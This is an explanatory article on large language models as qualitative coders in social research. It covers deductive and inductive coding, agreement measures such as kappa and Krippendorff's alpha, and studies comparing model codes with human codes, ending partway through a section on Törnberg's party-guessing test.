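# Large Language Models as Qualitative Coders in the Social Sciences

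## What qualitative coding is and how its quality is judged

Qualitative coding means assigning passages of text, or other material such as images and recordings, to categories of meaning called codes. Social scientists use it to turn interviews, speeches, news articles and social media posts into evidence. A sociologist might mark every passage in fifty interviews that expresses distrust of the police. A political scientist might measure populism by marking every paragraph of a speech that sets an honest people against a corrupt elite. The abstract concept that a researcher wants a code to capture, such as distrust or populism, is called a construct.

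For most of the method's history, people did this work by hand. In the last few years, researchers have also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to label in seconds passages that take a person minutes. Researchers disagree on whether a model can replace human coders, should only assist them, or has no place in some kinds of research. Much of the disagreement is about what good coding is, which social scientists disputed before these models existed.

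### One passage, coded two ways

For *Community experiences with police and implications for public health*, Zakkar, Jang and colleagues (2024) held group interviews with 39 people in Edmonton, Canada. They recruited the participants through a women's shelter, a drop-in organisation and a centre for newcomers. One participant found older officers more lenient and said of the younger ones, "they got a badge and a gun, they figure they're somebody special."

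Deductive coding applies a list of codes fixed in advance. For example, Zakkar and colleagues built a framework from procedural justice theory, which holds that people's satisfaction with the police depends on how fairly officers treat them, and looked for its categories in the transcripts. Suppose a coder tries the codes "discrimination", "disrespect" and "use of force" on the remark. Disrespect fits, since the speaker describes officers who think themselves above other people. Discrimination is doubtful, because the speaker does not tie the officers' manner to race, poverty or anything else about the people they meet. Use of force seems even less apt, because the speaker mentions a gun but does not describe anyone drawing it. Yet Zakkar and colleagues list the remark under use of force in their table of quotations. They may have relied on the surrounding conversation, which a reader of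 one sentence does not have.

In inductive coding, the coder develops codes from the material. A coder without a framework might note "young officers worse than old ones" beside one participant's remark. Another participant in the same study complained that recruits get only brief training before they receive a badge and a gun, and a third wanted officers to learn from their older colleagues. The coder could then merge the three notes into a code such as "power without experience". Zakkar and colleagues' framework instead classifies the first remark as an unsatisfactory experience and the other two as suggestions about police education. Both arrangements are defensible, but an analyst who counts passages per code would find a pattern about inexperience only if the notes were merged.

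### Codebooks, training and disagreement

Many studies combine the two approaches. In *Social Workers’ Reports on Needs and Recommendations to Enhance School Safety*, researchers coded a random tenth of the responses inductively, wrote a coding manual from the result, tested it on a second tenth, and then finalized it for the rest. Four trained coders worked in pairs, each coding alone before comparing results with a partner. The pairs agreed 90 to 93% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

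Such a manual is called a codebook. It lists the codes with definitions, examples and rules for applying them. Good entries also state what to leave out. The codebook for *Peer with a P versus a p*, a study of peer support workers, included both inclusion and exclusion criteria. An entry for "disrespect" in the police study might cover contempt, rudeness and self-importance in an officer's manner, exclude complaints about slow response, and give the badge-and-gun remark as an example.

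Coders then need practice. The two coders in *Barriers to following imaging guidelines for the treatment and management of patients* trained on transcripts from an earlier study of a different topic, under an expert in the coding scheme. In *Barriers to reducing preoperative testing for low-risk surgical procedures*, which used the same scheme, the coders checked their agreement every three interviews and reviewed any category where it had fallen. Such training conveys much that is never written down. Dunivin (2025), in *Scaling hermeneutics*, points out that human coders draw on the codebook, discussions with colleagues and spoken instructions, while a model has only the written text.

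When two coders still disagree, they can talk until they reach consensus, or a third person can decide. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, used a third person. Two experienced coders read 150 transcripts, which a language model had written to resemble interviews in refugee camps, and chose the speaker's main need in each. They disagreed on 5.3% of the transcripts, and a lead researcher settled those cases after reading both coders' reasons. The final codes became reference labels, which researchers use to score other coding. Coders who talk until they reach consensus may not choose the better reading, because a junior coder may give way to a senior one, or two tired coders may trade concessions. Researchers therefore have to calculate agreement from the codes assigned before any discussion. McDonald, Schoenebeck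 and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, distinguish agreement that coders reach through discussion from reliability, where they apply the same code independently.

Many qualitative researchers do not want an agreement score at all. In a sample of papers from two leading conferences on computing and human behaviour, McDonald and colleagues found that only about one in nine qualitative papers reported one. They defend the omission for several kinds of work. An ethnographer's field notes, for example, may make sense only to the person who was there, and codes that are still changing give two people nothing stable to agree on. The disagreement over scores reflects two traditions. One treats coding as measurement, so a second competent coder with the same codebook should get the same result. The other treats it as interpretation by a particular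 reader. Reflexive thematic analysis, which belongs to this second tradition, treats the researcher's own position as a resource and assumes no single correct coding. The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis* explains that, for its proponents, a high agreement score shows that two people have learned to code alike, not that their coding is accurate. Some researchers take a middle position and use a structured codebook without calculating a score. The statistics that follow belong to the measurement tradition, and using them means accepting its view of coding.

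### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of passages on which two coders made the same decision. Its weakness is that coders who guess also agree some of the time, and how often they do so depends on how common the code is. Cohen's kappa subtracts that expected agreement. With Ao for the agreement observed and Ae for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Kappa divides the agreement coders achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance, as Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

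For example, two coders might decide whether a single code, such as "distrust of police", applies to each of 200 passages. Both say yes to 40, both say no to 130, and they split on the other 30, with 15 in each direction. They agree on 170 of 200, or 85%. Each coder says yes to 55 passages (27.5%) and no to the other 145 (72.5%). If they had assigned the code at random in those proportions, both would say yes on 0.275 × 0.275 = 7.6% of passages and both would say no on 0.725 × 0.725 = 52.6%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore about 60.1%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601), or about 0.62.

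If a code is rare, two coders might both apply it to 2 of 200 passages, both leave it off 188, and each apply it alone to 5. Agreement rises to 95%. But each coder used the code only 7 times, and two coders who each applied it to 7 passages at random would be expected to agree on 93.2% of passages, nearly always because neither applied it. Kappa therefore falls to about 0.26.

| | Common code | Rare code |
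|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 40 | 2 |
| Both no | 130 | 188 |
| Only one yes | 30 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 95% |
| Expected by chance | 60.1% | 93.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.57 | 0.17 |

In January 2024, Dunivin had GPT-4 code 111 newspaper passages about the scholar and activist W. E. B. Du Bois. One code marked passages in which activists invoked him. The model matched the human reference labels on 90% of passages, but kappa was only 0.30. The code applied to 11 passages in the human labels and 6 in the model's output, and the published scores imply that only 3 passages were in both sets. Another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, was 0.89 for the same labels. Some methodologists prefer AC1 for rare categories because they think kappa is too harsh there. Dunivin rejects it because it gives so much credit for agreeing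 that a code is absent, which is a strong objection when a researcher wants to find the passages in which activists invoke Du Bois.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the disagreement observed and De the disagreement to expect if the codes had nothing to do with the passages. In his small example two observers, Meg and Owen, make yes/no judgements on ten items and match on six. Of their twenty judgements fourteen are no and six are yes, so pairing them at random would produce a mismatch about 44% of the time. The real rate was 40%. Alpha is 0.095, which is almost nothing, from coders who agreed on most items.

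Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing data, and it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, had five people judge whether newspaper articles made a political challenger look like a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the four categories into account and 0.48 when it treated all disagreements as equal, because most disagreements were between adjacent categories.

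They also object to kappa itself. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each coder uses the code, so it can rise when those rates differ. In the common-code example, suppose the same coder said yes in all 30 disagreements, and so used the code more often than the other. Kappa would rise slightly, to 0.63, while alpha would stay at 0.62. The difference is small here but grows as the coders' rates diverge.

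Jaccard similarity ignores passages where neither coder applied the code, and it does not correct for chance agreement. For one code, it is the number of passages where both coders applied it divided by the number where at least one did, which is 40 of 70 for the common code and 2 of 12 for the rare one. It is useful when a passage can carry several codes. If one coder gives the badge-and-gun remark "disrespect" and "use of force", and another gives it "disrespect" and "inexperience", they share one of the three codes used, so the score is 0.33.

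Standards for acceptable agreement differ. A widely cited scale from 1977 labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though McDonald and colleagues note that its creators called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Krippendorff's customary standard is 0.80, with 0.667 as the lowest value for tentative conclusions. The common code above, at 0.62, is therefore "substantial" on the 1977 scale but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. It is more defensible to decide before coding starts what level the planned analysis needs, and to justify the level by that use, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends.

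### Coders who agree and are wrong

Reliability is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is whether it captures the construct it is meant to capture. The coefficients above all measure reliability.

Two coders can agree perfectly and both be wrong. The codebook of Marston and colleagues has a category for discrimination that keeps someone from another service, such as health care. A refugee might say that clinic staff turn her family away because of where they come from, and two hurried coders, noticing the clinic and a sick child, might both code the passage as "medical treatment". If they do this with every such transcript and agree on everything else, kappa is 1. The coded data will then contain no discrimination of this kind, and an aid agency that relies on them will send medicine to people who are being refused entry to the clinic. A third coder with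 the same training would probably make the same mistake. To find it, someone has to check the passages against the definition or ask the refugees themselves.

Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers may agree because they share a prejudice. They still regard reliability as a precondition of validity, since coders who contradict each other cannot all be right unless the scheme is unsuited to the material. In machine coding, a model that matches human reference labels is only as valid as those labels. A model that returns the same code on every run is consistent, but that is only one meaning of "objective".

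### How a model codes a passage

The researcher gives the model instructions containing the task and the codebook, along with a passage to code, and the model returns a label. Fang and colleagues put the instructions in a system prompt, which stays the same throughout, and each passage in a user prompt. Their running example scores how specific students' study goals are. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, and a goal that names the day of the tutorial and the five articles to read for it scores 2. The model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text, given the prompt, and the label is a likely continuation. Fang and colleagues warn that the most likely continuation may not be the correct code.

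Dunivin's prompts gave the model a role and the definition of a code, and asked for reasons and a decision in a set format that a script could read. The reasons helped Dunivin revise the codebook. One code, "Academic Repute", was for passages in which academics engaged with Du Bois. Human coders understood it, but GPT-4 kept interpreting it as Du Bois's own standing as an academic. GPT-4 did better once Dunivin renamed the code "Out of the Mouth of Academics".

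Earlier supervised classifiers learned statistical links between features of a text and its label from a large set of passages that people had already coded, and did not use the codebook's definitions. Topic models needed no coded examples, but the groupings they formed were rarely the categories the researcher had in mind. With a language model, a researcher can change how passages are coded by editing a sentence in the prompt. Hand-coded passages are still needed to check the output, but far fewer than a classifier needs for training.

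The same ease makes the coder harder to identify. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, defines a machine coder as a specific model version together with its prompt and sampling settings. By this definition, "GPT-4 coded the data" is too vague to identify the coder. A configuration is a machine coder plus the rules for reading its output.

### Three roles for a model

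The most ambitious role for a model is to replace human coders, the subject of Haman's title. People write the codebook and check a sample, and the model codes everything else. The attraction is that a model can code very large data sets. Dunivin argues that occasional errors matter less in such data sets because random errors tend to cancel out, provided the errors are not systematically biased. A model that overlooks distrust of the police more often when the speaker is young would fail that condition however many passages it coded. For small collections such as interviews, Dunivin advises coding by hand, which is probably just as quick.

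A model can also work beside a human coder, either as a second coder or as an assistant. As a second coder, it labels the passages independently, and the researcher re-examines those where the two differ. As an assistant, it suggests codes that a person accepts or rejects. Haman cites experimental evidence that people who see a model's suggestions shift their labels towards them, which makes the model look more accurate when researchers then score it against those labels. An agreement score measures agreement between independent coders only if the person codes first or without seeing the model's answer.

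In the third role, the model is a discussion partner. The researcher asks it for possible themes, for a rival reading of a difficult passage, or for cases that do not fit a code, and keeps what is useful. This suits inductive work, and some interpretive researchers who would never hand over their coding may accept it. Researchers cannot calculate kappa for this role because the model does not produce a final set of labels.

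## Studies that compare model codes with human codes

Most of the evidence on model coding comes from one study design. People code a sample of texts with a codebook, a model codes the same texts with the same codebook, and researchers calculate how well the two sets of codes agree. If agreement is high enough, the model codes the remaining texts.

Whether a model agrees with a human coder well enough depends on how well people agree with each other on the same task. A kappa of 0.65 between model and coder is poor if two people reach 0.90, but about as good as anyone can expect if two people also reach 0.65. The better studies therefore have a second person or team code the sample too, and compare human-human agreement with human-model agreement.

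The texts used for scoring should also differ from those used to write the prompt. A researcher who rewords a prompt until the model codes 100 passages correctly knows only that the prompt fits those 100 passages. Dunivin drew separate random samples for developing the prompts and for scoring them. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), a study of online comments that pass moral verdicts, randomly split its hand-coded comments in half ten times.

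### Results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with crowd workers, people recruited online and paid by the task. *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowd workers at judging relevance, stance and framing, but not at sorting texts by topic. According to Haman, ChatGPT also cost about a thirtieth as much per item. The comparison attracted wide attention, but crowd workers have little training, and most social scientists would not rely on them for difficult codes.

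Chew and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, using 100 random documents from each of four published data sets: tweets by Donald Trump, BBC news articles, reports on water quality in Ukraine, and paragraphs disputing climate science. The documents already had published human codes, and the team coded them again, both by hand and with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The table shows how closely the team's hand codes and the model's codes each matched the published codes on some of the tasks, measured with Gwet's AC1.

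| Task | Second human team | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| News article: topic (5 codes) | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Tweet: criticises a person or idea | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Tweet: refers to another country | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Climate paragraph: type of claim (28 codes) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Water report: environmental problems | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Tweet: refers to an individual | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Tweet: has a word in capitals | 0.93 | 0.36 |
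| Tweet: contains a hashtag | 0.96 | 0.18 |

GPT-3.5 did about as well as the second human team at coding topics and criticism, but it made mistakes on hashtags and capitalised words, which a short script would have coded perfectly. It reported a hashtag in a tweet that had none, and found no capitalised words in a tweet containing "I LOVE YOU ALL".

Chew and colleagues could spot these failures before looking at any human codes. A model that guesses on a yes/no question tends to say yes about half the time, so they tested whether each code's share of yes answers differed from 50%. Among the tweet codes, the test flagged hashtags, capitals, references to individuals and use of the @ sign, the four codes on which the model did worst. It wrongly flagged two of the water codes, where the model's reasons looked sensible and about half the reports did seem to qualify. The test works well enough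 as a quick warning, provided someone then reads the output.

The water reports also show how a weak human baseline can make a model look better than it is. GPT-3.5 matched the published codes for "environmental problems" far better than the second team did. But that team worked independently of the original coders, from a brief codebook on a technical subject, and its score of 0.23 suggests that the code was poorly defined, so outperforming it is weak evidence of the model's coding ability.

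AC1 also overstates a model's performance on rare codes, which is why Dunivin rejects it. If people apply a code to 3 of 100 tweets and a model never applies it, AC1 is still 0.97. In the sample of Trump's tweets, GPT-3.5 applied the codes for his family, the police and marginalised groups to between 2 and 4 tweets each, with AC1 scores from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that never applied these codes might have scored about as well. The result for criticism is more informative, because GPT-3.5 applied that code to 30% of the tweets.

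Dunivin's own study used kappa and harder passages, taken from *New York Times* articles published between 1970 and 2023. The passages averaged 94 words and often had several people speaking or acting in them. GPT-4 scored above 0.60 on every code except the one for activists invoking Du Bois, and above 0.75 on three of the nine. Given the same prompts, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.34 across all nine. Much of the early pessimism about model coding was based on GPT-3.5 or older systems, and the change to GPT-4 alone was enough to make it out of date.

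### Newer models on texts written for the test

Haman's benchmark, ContentBench, shows how much low-cost models had improved by September 2025. Its first data set has 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research, each of which is sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, a question or a remark on procedure. Haman ran 59 low-cost models on them with one short prompt. The best matched the reference labels on more than 99% of posts and could have coded 50,000 posts for about five dollars. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the labels on 79.6% of posts in the half of the data set that has equal numbers of all five categories.

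The models differed in how well they recognised sarcasm. On average they recognised 93 to 96% of the posts in each of the other four categories but only 52% of the sarcastic ones. One post congratulated a trial of mindfulness before exams on a gain of 0.8 points out of 100, calling it "exactly the kind of robust, scalable impact we need". Only 11 of the 59 models coded it as sarcastic, and the others read it as praise. Small models that run on an ordinary computer did worst. Llama 3.2 3B coded 76% of the posts correctly in the balanced half but only 4% in the other half, which consisted of 500 sarcastic posts chosen because GPT-3.5 had misread them.

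Three leading models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1), rather than human coders, produced the reference labels in ContentBench. Haman kept a post only if all three models gave it the same label. Two of the three had also written the posts. Haman then checked every post by hand, but could see the models' label while doing so, which makes an error easier to miss. The scores therefore show that cheap models can reproduce the judgement of expensive ones on posts with a fairly clear answer. This is useful for anyone choosing a model on a budget, but, as Haman acknowledges, it is weaker evidence about whether models can replace people.

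Marston and colleagues did use human coders, on the 150 invented refugee interviews described earlier. In April 2026 they tested 46 configurations built on 20 models from six companies. They had each configuration code every transcript seven times and used its most frequent answer. The two human coders agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.94. Against the final human codes, 32 of the 46 configurations reached at least 0.80. The highest score was 0.92, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the lowest was 0.17, from Mistral Large 3.

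They also looked at the kinds of mistakes each model made. The human coders had rated the importance of every other need in each transcript, which made it possible to distinguish near misses, such as choosing a serious second need over the main one, from codes unrelated to what the speaker said. Among the better models, nearly all errors were near misses. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the main need 92.6% of the time, another important need 6.6% of the time, and an irrelevant one 0.9% of the time. Mistral Large 3 chose an irrelevant need 44.7% of the time. An agency using the codes to plan aid could tolerate Gemini's errors, but not Mistral's.

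These results have limits too. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the transcripts and was also one of the models tested, although it ranked below several others. Real interviews contain translation errors, dialect and distress that invented ones may lack. KoboToolbox, whose data-collection platform offers AI-assisted coding, ran the study. Marston and colleagues disclose this, and the people who set the reference codes took no part in writing the prompts.

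### OpenAI's test on more than a thousand tasks

A benchmark built on one task cannot show whether a model will do well on another. *GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) is the broadest attempt to answer that question. It introduces GABRIEL, a software package that sends texts and a definition to OpenAI's GPT models and collects the resulting ratings or labels in a spreadsheet. Asirvatham, the lead author, works at OpenAI, which sells access to those models. Mokski worked there while doing the research, and Shleifer is an economist at Harvard.

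The study began with about 317,000 text data sets on Hugging Face, a public repository. Filters for human labelling and open licences left about 2,200. A GPT model then screened these for suitable tasks, and 338 remained after screening and cleaning. These yielded more than 1,000 yes/no tasks, such as whether a news article is about sport or whether a speech opposes immigration, with up to 200 texts in each. Because the data sets were selected with filters, nobody could pick only the tasks on which GPT did well, which is an advantage over most earlier studies.

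GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 85% of texts in the median task, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 64%. For the middle half of tasks, GPT-5's accuracy lay between 71% and 94%. Asirvatham and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand text in general, and stress that the leading models scored around 50% or more even at the tenth percentile of tasks. But these were yes/no questions, so random guessing would also score 50%. The labels may therefore have been close to worthless on roughly one task in ten, and a researcher with a new codebook does not know in advance whether it belongs to that tenth. Estimating a task's difficulty beforehand can partly help. In conference slides from May 2026, Asirvatham and colleagues report that accuracy was lower on tasks that a model had predicted would be harder.

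The benchmark has no second human coder either. Answers are scored against the human labels, so nobody can tell whether 85% is better or worse than another trained person would score. Some of the remaining 15% must be due to errors in the human labels.

### Is the model as good as another person?

Asirvatham and colleagues could compare GPT-5's ratings with people's on three data sets, because several people had rated each item. The model's ratings correlated with the human average at 0.78 for the formality of sentences, 0.55 for the politeness of messages from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, and about 0.71 for Varieties of Democracy, in which experts rate countries year by year on matters such as press freedom.

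A correlation of 0.55 is better than it sounds because the human raters disagreed so much. For example, five people rated the politeness of the message "No, I didn't know that. Where does this 'rule' come from?" on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings ranged from 12.5 to 70.8, and GPT-5 gave it 48.

Asirvatham and colleagues measured how well a single person does by correlating each rater's scores with the average of the other raters' scores, then averaging these correlations. They compared the result with the correlation between the model's scores and the human average. The table gives rank correlations, which for two of the three data sets are slightly lower than the figures above.

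| Data set | One person with the others | GPT-5 with the human average | GPT-5 nano with the human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality of sentences | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Politeness of messages | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Democracy ratings (average of 21) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

There were 23 variables, counting each of the 21 democracy ratings separately. GPT-5 came closer to the consensus than a typical person on 13, did worse on 3, and was statistically indistinguishable from a typical person on 7. Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that GPT is generally indistinguishable from a human evaluator.

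The democracy ratings cannot support that conclusion about coding, because the model was given no text to code. The prompt named a country and a year, such as the United States in 1823, and asked for a rating. GPT-5 had to answer from what it had learned in training, which may include the published democracy scores and the large literature discussing them. The results for GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model that can store fewer facts, also suggest that the ratings depended on recall. It did slightly worse than GPT-5 on politeness and somewhat worse on formality, but its correlation on democracy was little more than half of GPT-5's. Because the democracy test measured the model's knowledge, it doesn't show how well the model would code text it has never seen, such as a researcher's unpublished interviews.

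Without the democracy ratings, 12 of the 13 wins disappear and only two variables remain. GPT-5 beat the typical person on politeness, where people agreed poorly with one another, and lost on formality, where they agreed closely. One would expect this if the model gives something like the average reader's reaction. Individual raters have moods and quirks that pull them away from the average, so a model without these will come closer to it, whether or not it understands politeness better. The same scoring would penalise a rater who noticed an insult that the others had missed.

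A high correlation also does not mean that the ratings match. If a model rated every message 20 points too polite, the correlation would still be perfect. This error would not affect a researcher's ranking of the messages, but it could distort the reported share of rude ones.

### Has the model seen the answers?

If a data set is public, a model trained on much of the internet may have seen the texts together with their human codes, and could repeat the codes without applying the definition. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, require that there be no such leakage for forecasts from text to be valid. In a test of coding, leakage would make a model look better than it will be on new texts.

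Asirvatham and colleagues tested whether models had memorised the labels by comparing their accuracy on data sets posted before and after their training data ended. A model cannot have memorised labels that appeared later, so if its accuracy depended on memorisation, it should fall on newer data sets. GPT-5's accuracy was 81.4% on tasks posted before the cut-off and 80.6% on those posted after. The other models showed no significant fall either. Small models also did nearly as well as large ones on the yes/no tasks, although they have much less capacity to store labels.

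This is good evidence against memory as the main explanation. It does not rule out a modest effect, since the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from a fall of 4.2 percentage points to a rise of 2.5. Some data sets may also have been available elsewhere before they reached Hugging Face, though Asirvatham and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much.

Another approach is to use human codes that were never public. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) did this with data from recent studies in leading journals. The tweets and Facebook posts might have been in a model's training data, but the original research teams' codes could not have been. The researchers also reused the original coders' instructions, word for word where they had them. In a single project, a researcher can more simply use codes they have just assigned to new interviews, which cannot be in any model's training data.

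### Does the model read the passage or guess from its surroundings?

A model might also reach the right code from indirect cues in the text. For example, it could code a speech as supporting environmental protection because the speaker appears to be on the left. Such codes would often be correct, so agreement with human coders would be high, but the variable would measure party rather than support for environmental protection. Any later finding that left-wing politicians care more about the environment would then partly result from how the model coded the speeches.

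Asirvatham and colleagues tested whether GPT would rate a left-wing speech as supporting environmental protection even if the speech didn't mention the environment. They had GPT write 1,000 campaign speeches for Labour politicians in Britain and told it to leave out anything about the environment. They then made a second version of each speech by adding paragraphs in favour of environmental protection. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating for environmental support was 94 with the added paragraphs and 2 without them. The rating for left-wing content hardly changed, so the model could recognise a speech as left-wing without assuming that it supported environmental protection.

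Asirvatham and colleagues repeated the test on reports that a web-searching GPT model had compiled about business regulation in American counties. After they removed the environmental passages, the ratings for strict environmental regulation fell by 81%, while ratings for local business taxes changed by less than 10%. The fall was smaller than it had been for the speeches, and they attribute much of the difference to environmental passages that the removal step missed.

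Another test used invented extracts from company earnings calls, set in late 2013, with a tone varied at random from gloomy to optimistic. GPT's ratings of each company's prospects followed the tone of the extract and were unrelated to the company's share returns in 2014, which were probably in the model's training data.

These tests are well designed to show whether a model invents a signal when the text has none. The standard prompt helps, since it forbids inferring one attribute from another. But coders more often face passages with a weak or ambiguous signal, which these tests don't cover because they remove every relevant sentence. A politician who says that "we owe something to the countryside" might mean conservation or farm subsidies, and a coder who knows the speaker's party may lean towards one reading. To test for this, a study would have to attribute the same ambiguous sentence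 to speakers from different parties and check whether the code changes.

### Which codes go well and which go badly

Across these studies, models do best when a passage explicitly states what the code is about. GPT-3.5 could already sort news by topic. In the refugee transcripts, only 3 of the 14 models that Marston and colleagues examined closely had unusual trouble with medical treatment, presumably because people who need a doctor tend to mention it.

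Models do worse on codes that depend on what a speaker implies. Sarcasm is the clearest case, although the best models can now handle the kind in ContentBench. Physical safety was difficult for 13 of the 14 models. Someone afraid of a neighbour or a guard may describe where she no longer walks at night without using the word "unsafe". Six of the 14 models coded fewer than 80% of the discrimination transcripts correctly, typically because they chose the code for the service the speaker had been refused. Marston and colleagues attribute the pattern to how directly people express each need. That fits safety and discrimination, but 10 of the 14 models also had trouble with water and sanitation, and people have no obvious reason to be indirect about problems such as a broken tap.

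Models also have difficulty with catch-all categories. None of the 14 models was strong at using "other" for needs outside the list, and they tended to choose the nearest named category instead. This is a problem for researchers because passages that fit no existing code often lead them to revise the codebook.

Long codebooks with overlapping definitions are also harder. GPT-3.5 did worse than the second human team on the 28 climate codes and better on the five news topics. But the climate paragraphs differed from the news articles in many other ways, and the human team also found them harder, so the codebook may not explain the whole difference. Dunivin's comparison is better because it holds the passages and codes constant. GPT-4 averaged a kappa of 0.68 when each prompt contained one code and 0.60 when it contained the whole codebook.

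Models match people much less often when they have to develop the codes themselves than in the deductive coding discussed so far. Marston and colleagues cite a study of medical education transcripts by Jennings and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4o applied a human codebook with an average kappa of 0.71. When GPT-4 produced its own codes, 31% matched the human ones, 26% were reasonable alternatives, and the researchers judged 42% unreasonable. A low match is less concerning here because two people would also produce different codes from the same transcripts, but that hardly explains the share judged unreasonable.

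### What raises agreement

Choosing a better model helps most, as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the Du Bois passages shows. Many models have since gained a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Marston and colleagues found that turning it on raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's alpha from 0.65 to 0.84 and Gemma 4 31B's from 0.73 to 0.87. Claude Opus 4.6, which already scored 0.82 without it, gained less. By Krippendorff's standard, the same model could therefore be unusable or reliable depending on one setting, which a researcher might turn off to save money.

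Asking for reasons before the label can have a similar effect in models without such a mode. It raised GPT-4's average kappa on the Du Bois codes from 0.59 to 0.68. But in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asking GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason without giving them examples slightly lowered agreement. Adding 14 coded comments to the prompt raised GPT-4o's alpha from 0.72 to 0.76. GPT-4 reached 0.75 with the examples alone and 0.79 when it was also asked to reason.

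A model's stated reasons can also help researchers revise the codebook, as they did for Dunivin. GPT-3.5 coded Trump's homeland security secretary as family, and its stated reason was that she belonged to his "political family". It did not count Florida Highway Patrol troopers as police because, it explained, they were a specific branch of law enforcement. Few people would need these categories clarified, but for a model, researchers have to specify in the codebook that family means relatives and that police includes state troopers. Chew and colleagues warn, however, that the stated reason may not be how the model arrived at its code, even if it is convincing.

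Haman describes how Farjam and colleagues (2025) reproduced expert codes by splitting the job into three separate steps: writing the prompt, classifying the text and judging the result. A person oversaw the process.

Rewriting a codebook for a model can change what a code measures. If a researcher keeps narrowing "disrespect" until the model and the coders agree, the code may end up covering only open insults. Agreement will have risen because the definition no longer includes the difficult cases, but researchers can't detect this from the agreement score. Someone has to compare the final wording with the construct the study was meant to measure.

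### What agreement cannot show

A model can get a high overall score while miscoding every transcript in one category. Of the 150 refugee transcripts, 19 were about discrimination. A model that coded only those 19 wrongly would match the human codes on 131 transcripts, or 87%, and would pass the 0.80 standard for alpha. Claude Opus 4.6 also matched on 87%, but it was among the models that recognised discrimination well. An agency concerned with discrimination could use Claude Opus 4.6 but not the hypothetical model, although their overall scores are the same.

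Agreement with human coders also doesn't show how the model arrived at its codes. Marston and colleagues found several cases in which a model coded a transcript as education, apparently because the speaker mentioned children, although the story wasn't about learning. That shortcut would match human codes nearly every time in a camp where most parents who talk about their children want a school, but it would fail in a camp where parents talk about their children because the children are hungry. This is one reason to be careful about applying one study's agreement score to another. Haman cites Goodall and colleagues (2026), who found that models coding ethnographic texts fell far short of usable accuracy, even on features that human coders identified consistently.

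When a model disagrees with the human coders, these studies always treat the disagreement as the model's error. One of Trump's tweets celebrated a ruling that he could end DACA, a programme that protects from deportation some people who were brought to the United States as children. Both human teams said that the tweet did not refer to immigration. GPT-3.5 said that it did, and was marked wrong. As models improve, more of the remaining disagreements are likely to be cases like this, where the model seems to be right, so comparison with human codes becomes a poorer guide to which model is best. Researchers need evidence from outside the coding to settle who is right. Törnberg, for example, scored both GPT-4 and human experts against the known party of each tweet's author. Researchers can also ask experts to judge the codes without telling them which came from a machine.

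## Tests that do not take human coders as the answer key

When researchers score a model against human codes, it can get a perfect score only by reproducing those codes exactly. Suppose the coders are right about 90 of 100 passages. A model that codes all 100 correctly will score 90%, while one that copies all their codes, including the ten mistakes, will score 100%. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that such scores can show that a model matches people but never that it does better.

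A second human coder does not help catch mistakes that both coders make. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) describes how people who read long or dense passages get tired and miss material that plainly fits a code. A standard from outside the coding team, such as a known fact or an expert's blind judgement, can expose such mistakes.

### Guessing a politician's party

Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, used Twitter messages by members of parliament, whose party is public record. The American sample had 250 messages from each of the two parties, all posted in the two months before an election. Törnberg left out replies, shared posts, messages with links and very short messages. A March 2023 version of GPT-4 classified each author as a Democrat or a Republican. Three researchers with doctorates in political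 science or a related field did the same task with the same instructions, and so did ten crowd workers per message.

| Who guessed | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% |
| Majority of the three experts | 86.0% |
| Most common answer of ten crowd workers | 85.4% |
| Average expert | 83.0% |
| BERT, a classifier trained on 10,000 other messages | 80.8% |
| Average crowd worker | 80.4% |

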